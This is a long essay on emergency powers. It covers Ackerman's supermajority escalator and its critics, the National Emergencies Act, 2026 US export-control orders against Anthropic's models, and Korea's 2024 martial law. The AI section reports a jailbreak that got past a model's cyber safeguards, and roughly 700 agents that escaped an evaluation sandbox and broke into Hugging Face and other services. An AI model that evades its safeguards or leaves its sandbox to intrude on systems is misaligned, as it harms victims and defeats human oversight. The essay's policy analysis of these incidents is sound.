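Under American law, a president's emergency can continue unless Congress overcomes his veto. In 2004 Ackerman proposed that an emergency should instead end every few months unless the legislature voted to continue it, by increasingly large majorities. In return, the government could briefly detain terrorism suspects without the evidence that criminal law normally requires.

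### Reassurance rather than survival

Most emergency clauses assume a threat to the state's existence, such as an invasion or a coup. Strict limits on emergency powers are hard to justify in such cases, because nobody knows in advance what the state will need to survive. Ackerman thinks terrorism is different. An attack might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but even if it destroyed Washington, al-Qaeda could not install its own government and police force. The surviving officials would fill the empty posts and continue governing.

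A successful attack damages the public's confidence that the government can protect it. Ackerman therefore gives emergency powers a "reassurance function". The government must act visibly and quickly to show that the failure was temporary and that it is trying to prevent a second strike. Since the state will survive, the greater danger is that it will become too strong in the long run. Politicians may respond to each attack with a repressive law, then pass a harsher one when a different group strikes anyway.

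Ackerman considers two alternatives, treating terrorism as war or as crime. A war between states ends with a treaty or surrender, and only some people belong to the enemy's army. A war on terrorism has no such endpoint, and anyone might be a secret member of al-Qaeda, so a president with wartime powers could detain anyone indefinitely. Criminal law has contained the Mafia, but terrorists openly challenge the government's authority, while gangsters are usually content to leave the elected mayor in office.

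Ackerman also does not think judges can manage the problem alone. They tend to permit harsh measures in a crisis and regret it later, as they did with the wartime removal of Japanese Americans. The ruling that upheld the removal had few defenders by the 1980s, but the Supreme Court did not repudiate it until 2018. If attacks come every decade or so, judges may approve several rounds of repression before they reconsider the first.

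Ackerman would allow a declaration of emergency only after an actual attack. Security services always report serious threats, usually in secret, so a president who needed only a "clear and present danger" could find one at almost any time. Some people suggested a fixed threshold to him, such as a thousand deaths, but he preferred to let legislators judge whether an attack had killed large numbers of civilians and made further large attacks likely.

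Ackerman's rules are for terrorism. He would write separate rules for wars and natural disasters, as Canada has done. Canada's Emergencies Act requires parliament to renew a public-order emergency every 30 days but a war emergency only every 120 days.

### The supermajoritarian escalator

The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, and for at most two weeks if it was not. The emergency would then lapse unless a simple majority approved it for two or three months. A 60 per cent vote could extend it for two more months, and a 70 per cent vote for another two. After that, every further extension would need 80 per cent.

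The table applies these percentages to chambers the size of the US Senate and House of Representatives, assuming that every member votes and there is no tie-breaking vote. In the larger chamber, 70 per cent of the 435 members is 304.5, so 305 must agree.

| Stage | Share needed | Votes needed out of 100 | Votes needed out of 435 | Members who can end it, out of 100 | Members who can end it, out of 435 |
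|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three months after the executive acts alone | More than half | 51 | 218 | 50 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60% | 60 | 261 | 41 | 175 |
| Next two months | 70% | 70 | 305 | 31 | 131 |
| Every extension after that | 80% | 80 | 348 | 21 | 88 |

The 80 per cent rule therefore applies six or seven months after the first vote. If both chambers must approve an extension, either can end the emergency by refusing. Twenty-one senators, who might come from only eleven states, could end it even if every member of the House wanted it to continue.

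Ackerman expects the later votes to affect behaviour from the start. A president who will need opposition votes in a few months has reason to use his powers carefully. A legislator who worries about civil liberties can support the first declaration, when her opposition would not have stopped it, and then say at a later vote that she has backed the president twice and will not do so again. The governing party also finds it harder to campaign as the country's only saviour when the emergency depends on its opponents' votes.

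Ackerman's scheme also prevents a government from declaring a new emergency by simple majority as soon as the old one lapses. The required share of votes falls on the same timetable by which it rose, so a government that has just lost an 80 per cent vote must wait two months before 70 per cent is enough.

A fixed limit on the length of an emergency would be simpler. Poland's constitution, for example, allows 90 days and a single extension of 60. Ackerman objects that such a limit tempts a government to break the law if it still faces a real danger when the time runs out. With an escalator, an overwhelming majority can always extend the emergency.

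South Africa's three-fifths rule for renewals gave Ackerman a working example. A simple majority can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it for up to three months. Later renewals need 60 per cent, and the threshold never rises further. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, more than the 240 required, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party. A further step to 70 per cent would have required 280 votes, and therefore some from outside the party.

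France's extensions of its state of emergency show why it matters whether the escalator counts votes cast or the full membership. After gunmen killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the National Assembly extended the emergency by 551 votes to 6. In February 2016 it extended it again by 212 to 31. That majority was 87 per cent of the votes cast, enough for any step of the escalator, but only 37 per cent of the Assembly's 577 members. In July, days after an attack in Nice killed 86 people, 489 members voted for another extension, which was 85 per cent of the full membership. Ackerman thinks modern societies are too divided to sustain 80 per cent for long unless terrorists keep striking. The French votes suggest that legislators may sustain it for longer than he expects if the rule counts only votes cast.

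### Giving the opposition the files

Because the escalator makes the government depend on opposition votes, it gives the government a stronger reason to hide its mistakes, and mass arrests after an attack will produce many. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would also nominate three of its members for chair, and the governing party would choose the one it objected to least. If the president's opponents already controlled Congress, they would run the committees, since the aim is to break the executive's monopoly on information.

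The government would have to give the committees complete and immediate access to its documents. The committees, rather than the government, would decide what to publish. They would report to the other legislators before each vote, in secret session if necessary, and those legislators could tell the public the main points. After the emergency, an opposition-led inquiry would have a year to publish its findings.

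Ackerman expects the committees to keep some secrets, because an opposition that published everything would be accused of helping terrorists. He also recognizes that a committee run by the president's own party can provide effective oversight, as Senator Harry Truman's famously tough committee did under his fellow Democrat Franklin Roosevelt during the Second World War. But a chairman like Truman won't always be available, and giving oversight to the president's rivals makes it depend less on the chairman's character.

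### Detention, compensation and the courts

The main emergency power would be to detain people without even reasonable suspicion. Ackerman accepts that most of those detained would be innocent. The security services would by definition have failed to foresee the attack, so they would be searching almost blindly. But a wide search might catch a few people planning the next one.

Under Ackerman's proposal, a detainee would soon appear before a judge, and the prosecutor would have to state on the record why officers had arrested him. The detainee could not yet challenge the reasons, but the hearing would keep him from disappearing into detention. It would also commit the officers to an account that he could use in a lawsuit if they had made it up. After 45 to 60 days, the government would have to produce hard evidence or release him. It could not then rearrest him as he left the courthouse and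 hold him for another two months.

In the meantime, judges would enforce an absolute ban on torture, and regular visits from lawyers would help expose any torture that occurred. The law professor Alan Dershowitz had proposed that judges issue torture warrants in extreme cases. Ackerman replies that a judge who deliberated properly would be too slow to help stop a ticking bomb, and one who hurried would end up approving requests without scrutiny. He adds that officials who had tortured people would want the emergency to continue, because they might face punishment when it ended.

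The government would also pay innocent detainees for their time in custody. In 1988 Congress gave surviving Japanese American internees $20,000 each. Ackerman calculates that this was worth $3.36 a day in 1945 money for someone held for two years. He would take the payments from the security services' budget, to give them a reason to find out quickly whom they had arrested by mistake. He concedes that Congress might reimburse them, which would weaken the incentive.

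Ackerman gives courts two jobs, protecting individual detainees and protecting the system. They would normally leave the first declaration of emergency to the legislature, because a proper review would take too long. Their most important task would come if a popular president lost a vote to extend the emergency and refused to give up his powers. The legal question would be unusually simple, since the vote might have been 75 to 25 when the law required 80 percent. The courts would immediately begin hearing detainees' petitions for release. Officials across the country would have to choose between the president and the constitution, and Ackerman hopes that at least some would hand their prisoners over to the judges, though he does not claim that this would always work.

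### Is reassurance a good enough reason to detain people?

Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, attacks the proposal on moral grounds. He considers it wrong to imprison people who pose no danger in order to calm everybody else, because it uses them as a means to a public relations end. In his view, neither a majority vote, however large, nor compensation paid afterwards can make this acceptable.

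Cole also doubts that mass detention catches terrorists. By January 2004 the US government had detained more than 5,000 foreigners in its campaign against terrorism. It had charged three with a terrorism-related crime, and a jury had acquitted two of them of the terrorism charges. A judge threw out the third man's conviction later that year. Cole found the same pattern in the arrests of radicals after the bombings of 1919, which identified no bombers, and in the internment of 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry, among whom the government found no saboteurs or spies.

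Ackerman answers that politicians will respond to public fear whatever civil libertarians say, so it is better to agree on limits beforehand. In a later reply, which *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge 2004) discusses, he said he feared a "double whammy", a second murderous strike soon after the first. Preventing a second strike would be a much better reason for detention than reassuring the public. But it depends on dragnets catching the right people, and Cole's three examples suggest that they seldom do. Requiring at least reasonable suspicion would answer much of Cole's objection and leave the voting rules intact.

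Cole also sees a contradiction in the compensation scheme. If the law allows detention without suspicion, officers do nothing wrong when they detain an innocent person, so it is unclear what the payment is meant to deter. Ackerman's comparison with land is a reasonable reply. A government that lawfully takes a field for a road must still pay for it, and having to pay discourages it from taking more than it needs. But the comparison also shows why the scheme is troubling, since the government can take someone's liberty as long as it can pay for it.

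Tribe and Gudridge make the more practical criticism that a responsible government should mainly try to prevent attacks, and worry about looking effective only afterwards. Much of the useful work is dull and permanent, such as improving how agencies share and analyse information. The proposed powers are therefore too broad and too brief. Dramatic arrests might even make people less safe, because a reassured public will put less pressure on the government to do the dull work.

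Ackerman would also let the emergency statute authorise surveillance and information processing, but that doesn't explain why work that must continue every day should depend on an emergency. His case is stronger for powers that a country would never accept permanently.

Ackerman's assumption that large attacks will recur is another weak point. He wrote that even four or five attacks on the scale of September 2001 would devastate civil liberties by 2050, but the United States has not suffered another so far. Tribe and Gudridge also doubted that each attack would produce more panic than the last, since people in countries with frequent terrorism have often learned to live with it. They added that a six-month emergency every five years would be in force a tenth of the time, which is hardly exceptional.

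### Would the safeguards work?

The escalator would start too late to help many detainees. Cole expects most arrests in the first weeks after an attack, when a simple majority is enough. Someone arrested the day after the attack would reach the 60-day limit at about the time of the first 60 per cent vote, so the time limit matters much more to that person than the voting rule. Ackerman can answer that police and prosecutors will prepare for the later votes from the beginning, but this is a prediction about how they will behave under pressure.

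The scheme would also not have covered most of the arrests that followed September 2001. Cole notes that the government used emergency powers for only three of its domestic detainees and relied on ordinary powers, chiefly immigration law, for the rest. One of the three was José Padilla, an American citizen whom the military held for more than three years as an "enemy combatant". Ackerman argues that under his statute the government would have had to charge Padilla or release him with compensation much sooner. He is probably right, but the statute would not have helped the thousands whom the government detained under ordinary law. A statute that limits emergency powers also needs to stop officials from achieving the same result through other powers.

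The two men also disagree about which institution to trust. Judges had freed eleven of Cole's clients whom the government wanted to detain on secret evidence, but he had not managed to interest Congress in any of them. He argues that courts protect people over time, because a ruling after one emergency can prohibit a tactic in the next. Legislatures have a poor record. Congress funded the camps that held Japanese Americans, and in 1920 its members threatened to impeach Louis Post for cancelling deportations.

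These examples concern majorities, however, and under the escalator a determined minority can end an emergency. To check whether such a minority existed, Ackerman used scores from the ACLU, a civil liberties group, for the House that sat during the September 2001 attacks. On fifteen issues, 115 members had voted the ACLU's way at least 80 per cent of the time. That is more than the 88 needed to end an emergency at the last step, though their votes on other bills do not prove that they would defy a popular president over terrorism.

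A small minority could also end an emergency too soon. Cole thinks the scheme assumes without evidence that terrorist threats are short-lived. Ackerman would accept longer intervals or a lower final percentage, and says almost any escalator is better than none. He also assumes that a second major attack would bring back the missing votes. The French vote after the Nice attack supports this assumption, but a government with good secret evidence of a coming attack would still have to persuade its rivals beforehand.

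Tribe and Gudridge worry that repeated votes will make legislators more extreme. They cite research by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on how members of a group suppress their doubts and push one another towards stronger versions of their existing beliefs. Supermajority rules may increase the effect. If doubters vote with the majority, the emergency could be extended when it should have ended. They say Ackerman answered that such research applies better to juries than to legislatures. His plan also puts members of rival parties on the oversight committees, and Tribe and Gudridge accept that this might help. Rival parties could equally become so hostile that the opposition ended every emergency as soon as it could. Both possibilities are guesses, because nobody has tested a four-step escalator.

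Their best objection concerns emergency powers other than detention. If the statute lists these powers in advance, they may not suit the crisis. An attack on the electricity grid in midwinter calls for different measures from a hunt for a suicide bomber. If the statute leaves the powers open, Congress must weigh liberty against security in the days after an attack, when it is least able to do so. Separate lists for different emergencies, on the Canadian model, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

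### Would anyone pass it?

In his 2006 article *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule argued that Ackerman's account of the problem undermines his solution. If legislators panic and defer to the president, they will not pass the statute Ackerman proposes, or will repeal it when an attack comes. Legislators independent enough to pass and keep the statute could restrain the president without it.

The obvious reply is that the same legislators behave differently at different times. People who expect to be tempted often take precautions, and five years after one attack, Congress can set rules for the morning after the next. Ackerman admits that a simple majority could repeal the statute, even after failing to get the 80 per cent vote needed to extend the emergency. But members would have to vote openly to destroy a safeguard adopted in calmer times, and some who would support another two months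 of emergency might refuse. Judges would also take a repeal as a warning to scrutinize whatever followed much more closely.

Vermeule's argument is therefore too simple, because a legislature that is too weak to resist a crisis without a rule may still be strong enough to make one in advance. South Africa's constitution-makers adopted their 60 per cent rule while they remembered the long emergencies of apartheid. The United States gives Vermeule more support. When the House debated the National Emergencies Act in 1975, with no attack to respond to, it rejected an amendment that would have ended each emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it.

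### The National Emergencies Act

Congress had good reason to legislate. Between the Depression and the 1970s, it had passed 470 statutes that gave presidents extra powers in a national emergency. A Senate committee found that the emergencies declared in 1933, 1950, 1970 and 1971, which activated those powers, were all still in force. President Truman's 1950 declaration, made during the Korean War, had later served as a basis for the embargo against Cuba.

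The National Emergencies Act of 1976 cleared these away and set a common procedure. The president must publish each declaration, name the statutes he intends to use, and report to Congress on his orders and spending. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, which takes only a notice. Each chamber "shall meet" every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Ackerman and Cole both reported in 2004 that neither chamber had ever done so, and courts had declined to enforce the duty.

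At first, Congress could end an emergency by a resolution of both chambers, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about another law, that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Congress then amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if all members vote. Under the final step of the escalator, 21 senators or 88 representatives would be enough to end an emergency.

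The difference mattered in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border after Congress refused him the money he wanted for a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. The emergency would have ended if it had needed the approval of even a simple majority in Congress. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution.

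Legislators can also avoid voting at all. In March 2025, House leaders wanted to block a vote on ending one of the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs. The National Emergencies Act sets the deadline for such a vote in calendar days, so the House passed a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for that purpose. Under Ackerman's escalator, an emergency lapses unless legislators vote to extend it, so the same tactic would have ended this one.

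Most of today's emergencies rest on IEEPA, the statute in the tariff case. The Congressional Research Service counted 77 emergencies in which presidents had invoked it by September 2025, 46 of them still in force. Trump has since added at least one, over Cuba. The count excludes emergencies that rely only on other statutes, such as the one he declared at the Mexican border in January 2025.

Ackerman's rules would not suit all of these emergencies. Many are the legal basis for long-running sanctions that few members of Congress oppose. Renewing 46 emergencies every two months would take 276 votes a year in each chamber, and legislators would soon approve renewals without reading them. If Congress wants sanctions to last for decades, it can put them in ordinary statutes, which do not require an emergency.

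## Government orders against AI systems in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the newest models from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The public got Fable back on 1 July. The National Law Review calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced AI model. The government declared no emergency, so the limits that American law places on declared emergencies never applied.

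### Two accounts of the danger

On 9 June, Anthropic released two forms of the same underlying model, Fable and Mythos. It made Fable generally available, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to help them defend their software.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that bypassed its safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The next day the government demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models, and shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order.

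Lutnick cited national security in his letter but did not describe the threat. The government's case is serious, but it comes mostly from what officials posted online or told reporters. Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the general public, and only safeguards kept Fable's users from the same abilities. A company that both sides trusted had now got past those safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who wrote that the jailbreak could provide a working cyber weapon. He also wrote that the government used export controls reluctantly, after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds an official's explanation that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, while the government strengthened its defences. Officials could restore access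 if they were wrong about the danger, but nobody could undo an attack on a bank or a power station.

Officials may have had other worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays a claim from unnamed sources that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the jailbreak, but does not say what evidence supports it.

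Anthropic disputed most of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company claimed that the jailbreak essentially amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but claimed that every model it tested could do the same, including much weaker ones. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes one outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic and thought the government's response was far out of line with the report's findings.

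The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce, while officials compared the models' full abilities. One official told Axios that no other model yet passed the bar Mythos had set. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, withdrawing Fable did little to stop anyone from finding those particular flaws. But officials could reasonably fear that someone who had found one way past the safeguards would find a more damaging one.

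Accounts also differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details. Relations were already bad because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

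### The order and the seven questions

Nobody declared an emergency. The closest equivalent was Lutnick's own decision that the models needed a licence, which his department also received the power to grant or refuse. He used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it must obtain a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation.

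Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal bases for the letter. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country and did not say which military-intelligence use he feared. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

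The harder legal question is whether using an AI model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, especially as the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could respond that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers if they collect enough of them.

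Rozenshtein found the authority at least plausible on its face. It clearly covers the weights, which some of Anthropic's foreign employees handle, and might cover answers that help someone build a cyber weapon. However, he noted that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover such access. The legal basis for the order was therefore much stronger as applied to a few engineers than to the public.

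The order applied only to foreigners' access, but everyone lost access. Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. In the Belmarsh case, Lord Bingham made a similar point about detaining only foreign terrorism suspects. The order probably singled out foreigners because officials wanted the models withdrawn and export law, which regulates foreigners' access, was the quickest way to do it.

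It was unclear how long the order would last. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to lift it and who would decide. They also requested the technical evidence and asked whether he had given public notice before treating the models as an emerging technology. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), could pressure Lutnick but not stop him. They wanted a reply by 26 June.

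Courts had more power to stop the order, but less than usual. As the essay *The Captured Exception* points out, Congress exempted export-control decisions from the main statute on court review of agencies. Someone can still argue in court that an official exceeded his statutory powers or violated the constitution, so the essay goes too far in concluding that there was nowhere to contest the letter. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for the court to stop.

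Anthropic's staff carried out the order under threat of criminal and civil penalties, and had both models offline by about ten that night. Officials did not need police because the company controlled access to the models. The same method would not work on an open-weight model because anyone can download and run its files.

The government lifted the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also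 blocked more harmless requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research.

The new classifier gives the government some support, since it came within three weeks of the order and fixed the problem the order had raised. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what had satisfied the department about access by foreigners, the stated target of the order. Other companies had also learned what might happen to them. Around the same time, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request.

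### An order without a declared emergency

Lutnick relied on a permanent statute, so the National Emergencies Act, which requires published declarations and yearly renewals, did not apply. The Act applied in August, when Trump invoked emergency economic powers over the electricity grid in *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (The White House, 2026).

Export controls also once rested on emergency law. The statute behind them lapsed in 2001, and according to *The Captured Exception*, presidents kept them in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year until Congress passed the 2018 act. If Lutnick had sent his letter in 2017, it would have rested on a declared emergency, and the annual renewal would hardly have restrained him. But the emergency statute, IEEPA, bars controls on "informational materials", and according to the Harvard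 Law Review essay, a model's answers arguably qualify. The 2018 act has no such limit, so the ordinary law may have left Lutnick freer in this respect than the emergency law would have.

Lutnick cited a statute for his order and did not claim what Locke called prerogative. If the statute does not cover remote use, however, the order looks much like prerogative, and Locke would judge it by whether it served the public. The fear that a cyber weapon was loose resembles Locke's example of a fire spreading from house to house. Locke's warning about precedent is just as relevant, since the limited release of GPT-5.6 came about two weeks after the order.

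The missing declaration would matter little to Schmitt, who looked for whoever actually decides. *The Captured Exception* uses his theory to connect the June letter with an executive order Trump signed ten days earlier, which set up voluntary testing of advanced models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The essay argues that the government avoided a general rule so that it could decide each case itself. Some officials apparently saw the voluntary scheme as more than voluntary, since they complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" it.

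This fairly describes the position AI companies were in, but it does not make Lutnick a sovereign. He was closer to Schmitt's commissioned official, because he left the rest of the legal order alone and restricted two products using a power that Congress had granted and could take back.

Rossiter would object that the same man began the order, held the power and decided when to end it, which breaks two of his rules that are easiest to check. He might add that a licence for two products is too small a matter to call constitutional dictatorship. Levinson and Balkin's broader version fits better because an agency used an existing statute, judged for itself whether the conditions were met, and faced no legal check quick enough to matter.

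Ackerman would not have allowed a state of emergency, because no attack had happened. Even after an attack, he would let the executive act alone for at most two weeks, and these controls lasted 18 days. However, his time limit starts with a declaration, so an official who uses an ordinary statute never triggers it. For the same reason, his scheme would not have covered the immigration detentions after September 2001. Congress could fix this by putting the time limit on the power itself, so that an "is informed" letter would lapse after a fixed period unless someone other than the Commerce Secretary renewed it.

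A time limit would not help officials choose a better measure. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has no trusted process for judging the security risks of advanced models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. In June, for example, a suitable rule might have required Anthropic to block the reported technique within days while independent testers checked how much harm it could do.

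### Learning that an emergency exists

Whoever declares an emergency must first know about it. In a flood, officials can read the river gauges themselves, but in June 2026 they acted on a report from Amazon, which had a large stake in Anthropic. A month later, they depended even more heavily on a company for information.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack during an evaluation of their hacking skills, when they were supposed to be isolated. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages.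 It's time for a kill switch* (2026) describes the agents roaming the internet unchecked for four days and using exposed logins to get into at least four other services.

A law that settles who may order a shutdown is of little use until officials know where to send the order. If the president had declared an emergency on 16 July, officials would have known that someone had attacked Hugging Face, but not whose computers to shut down. They could have ordered every AI company to stop its agents, which would have disrupted thousands of innocent businesses, or waited for one of the companies to recognise its own agents.

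Most of the evidence was in OpenAI's records. A company in that position may want to stop the damage, but it also knows that a confession could bring lawsuits or a shutdown. Gross's model has a similar weakness because it depends on officials admitting what they did. Even an honest company may take a long time to discover what happened. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April.

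Companies that report on one another have interests too. Amazon's warning was more credible because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from Fable's withdrawal. A report from a direct competitor would deserve more suspicion. Victims are often a better source, as Hugging Face was, but they may know only that they are under attack. To identify an AI system quickly, the government would need to have its own access to company records or require companies to search them and report within a fixed time. Anthropic's voluntary promise in June to report serious jailbreaks covers only part of this.

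### Should anyone declare an AI emergency?

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he warned of machines escaping human control and spoke after Anthropic had announced a halt to the development of its most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists some of the incidents that he thought had already shown the danger, including one in which, he claimed, an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system.

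Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law. He did not ask the president to declare a national emergency, which a senator cannot do himself. With Representative Greg Casar, he had announced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that a new federal department would oversee the industry, and that companies that disobeyed could be broken up and their executives could face long prison sentences. Sanders planned to reintroduce the bill in January.

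The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, replied that the word "emergency" could do harm even though Sanders had not invoked any emergency powers. It argued that calling AI's general progress an emergency might make people less willing to believe a later warning about a real one, such as a widespread cyberattack. It also argued that requiring government approval for new technology means losing the technology's benefits, and that AI already helps people respond to natural disasters and spot hazards at work.

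Cato is right that a danger that may last for decades is a poor reason to declare an emergency, since nobody could say when it had ended. But this is a weak objection to Sanders's bill, which Congress would debate and could amend like any other. Sanders compared AI to a restaurant that makes its customers ill, which a health department would close. Health departments do this under ordinary law, so his comparison supports a permanent regulator, and he could have made the same case without the word "emergency". He could also answer Cato that serious AI-assisted cyberattacks had already begun, though investigators would still have to establish the causes of some of the incidents he cites.

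Cato's reply also mentions proposals that Kevin Frazier published for the Cato Institute in October. Frazier accepts that an AI system might one day cause a genuine emergency, and wants legislators to limit the response beforehand. He is mainly concerned with state governors. Lawmakers wrote many state emergency statutes for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but defined disasters so broadly that a governor might apply the emergency powers to AI. Those powers can include suspending regulations, restricting movement and taking over private property.

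His plan has several parts:

- A governor could declare an AI emergency only on objective findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own warning would not be enough.
- The declaration would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it.
- Even a ratified emergency would expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
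- The law would list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking private property.

Frazier wants these rules in place before a crisis because states made similar reforms too late during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days, but by then the governor had used his powers and the question had become partisan. Unlike Ackerman, Frazier does not ask for a larger majority at each renewal, so a governor whose party controlled the legislature could keep an emergency going, though the party's members would have to vote for it in public. The ban on taking property is also debatable, because seizing a data centre may be the only way to stop an AI system whose owner refuses to cooperate.

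The July attack shows how hard it could be to meet the requirement for independent findings. If a governor had declared an emergency on 11 July, the 14 days would have ended on 25 July. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, but METR and OpenAI did not publish their reports until 26 August, so legislators would have had to rely largely on the company's word. Frazier says his rules would still let a governor respond in the first hours of a crisis. For that to be true, the technical body would need access to the company's records from the start, and it would have to give a provisional finding very quickly and a fuller one before the vote.

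Frazier's limits, like Ackerman's, take effect only after a declaration, so similar federal rules would not have affected Lutnick's order in June. If Congress had attached a 14-day limit to the letter itself, the order would have lapsed on 26 June unless legislators approved it. Fable's users could then have returned five days sooner than they did. Lutnick let the first approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June.

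## What changes when AI systems carry out emergency orders

Frazier's rules, like most earlier models, constrain whoever gives emergency orders and pay little attention to the people who carry them out, although nearly every model depends on those people. Ferdinand II could dismiss Wallenstein because most of the army obeyed the emperor. Ackerman hopes that if a president lost a vote and ignored the result, some officials would hand their prisoners over to the judges. Even Posner and Vermeule, who expect little from courts, think a president needs the cooperation of his officials. These writers assume, though they rarely say so, that an order has to pass through many people, any of whom may delay, leak or refuse it. A government that uses AI systems to carry out its orders removes some of those people from the process.

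### Six hours in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused his opponents, who controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. An army decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members demands it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of the 300 members could reach the chamber and vote before soldiers cleared it.

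The special forces arrived late after an officer responsible for Seoul's restricted airspace held up their helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. Their commander, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak did not carry out the order, and Yoon denied giving it. A colonel from another unit testified that he had told his reinforcements to stop before they crossed the river to the Assembly.

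Others did obey. Police closed the Assembly's gates, so some lawmakers climbed the fence. Soldiers broke windows to get in while staff piled furniture against the doors. By about 1 a.m., 190 members had reached the chamber, and all voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party. The cabinet formally lifted it at about 4:30 a.m. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

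The cabinet had not stopped Yoon. He called 11 members to his office that evening, and several testified that he simply informed them of his decision. He called nine others too late or not at all. He later falsified the official proclamation to hide this, then destroyed it. Kim reported in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) that he received a final seven-year sentence that July for these acts and for using his guards to resist arrest.

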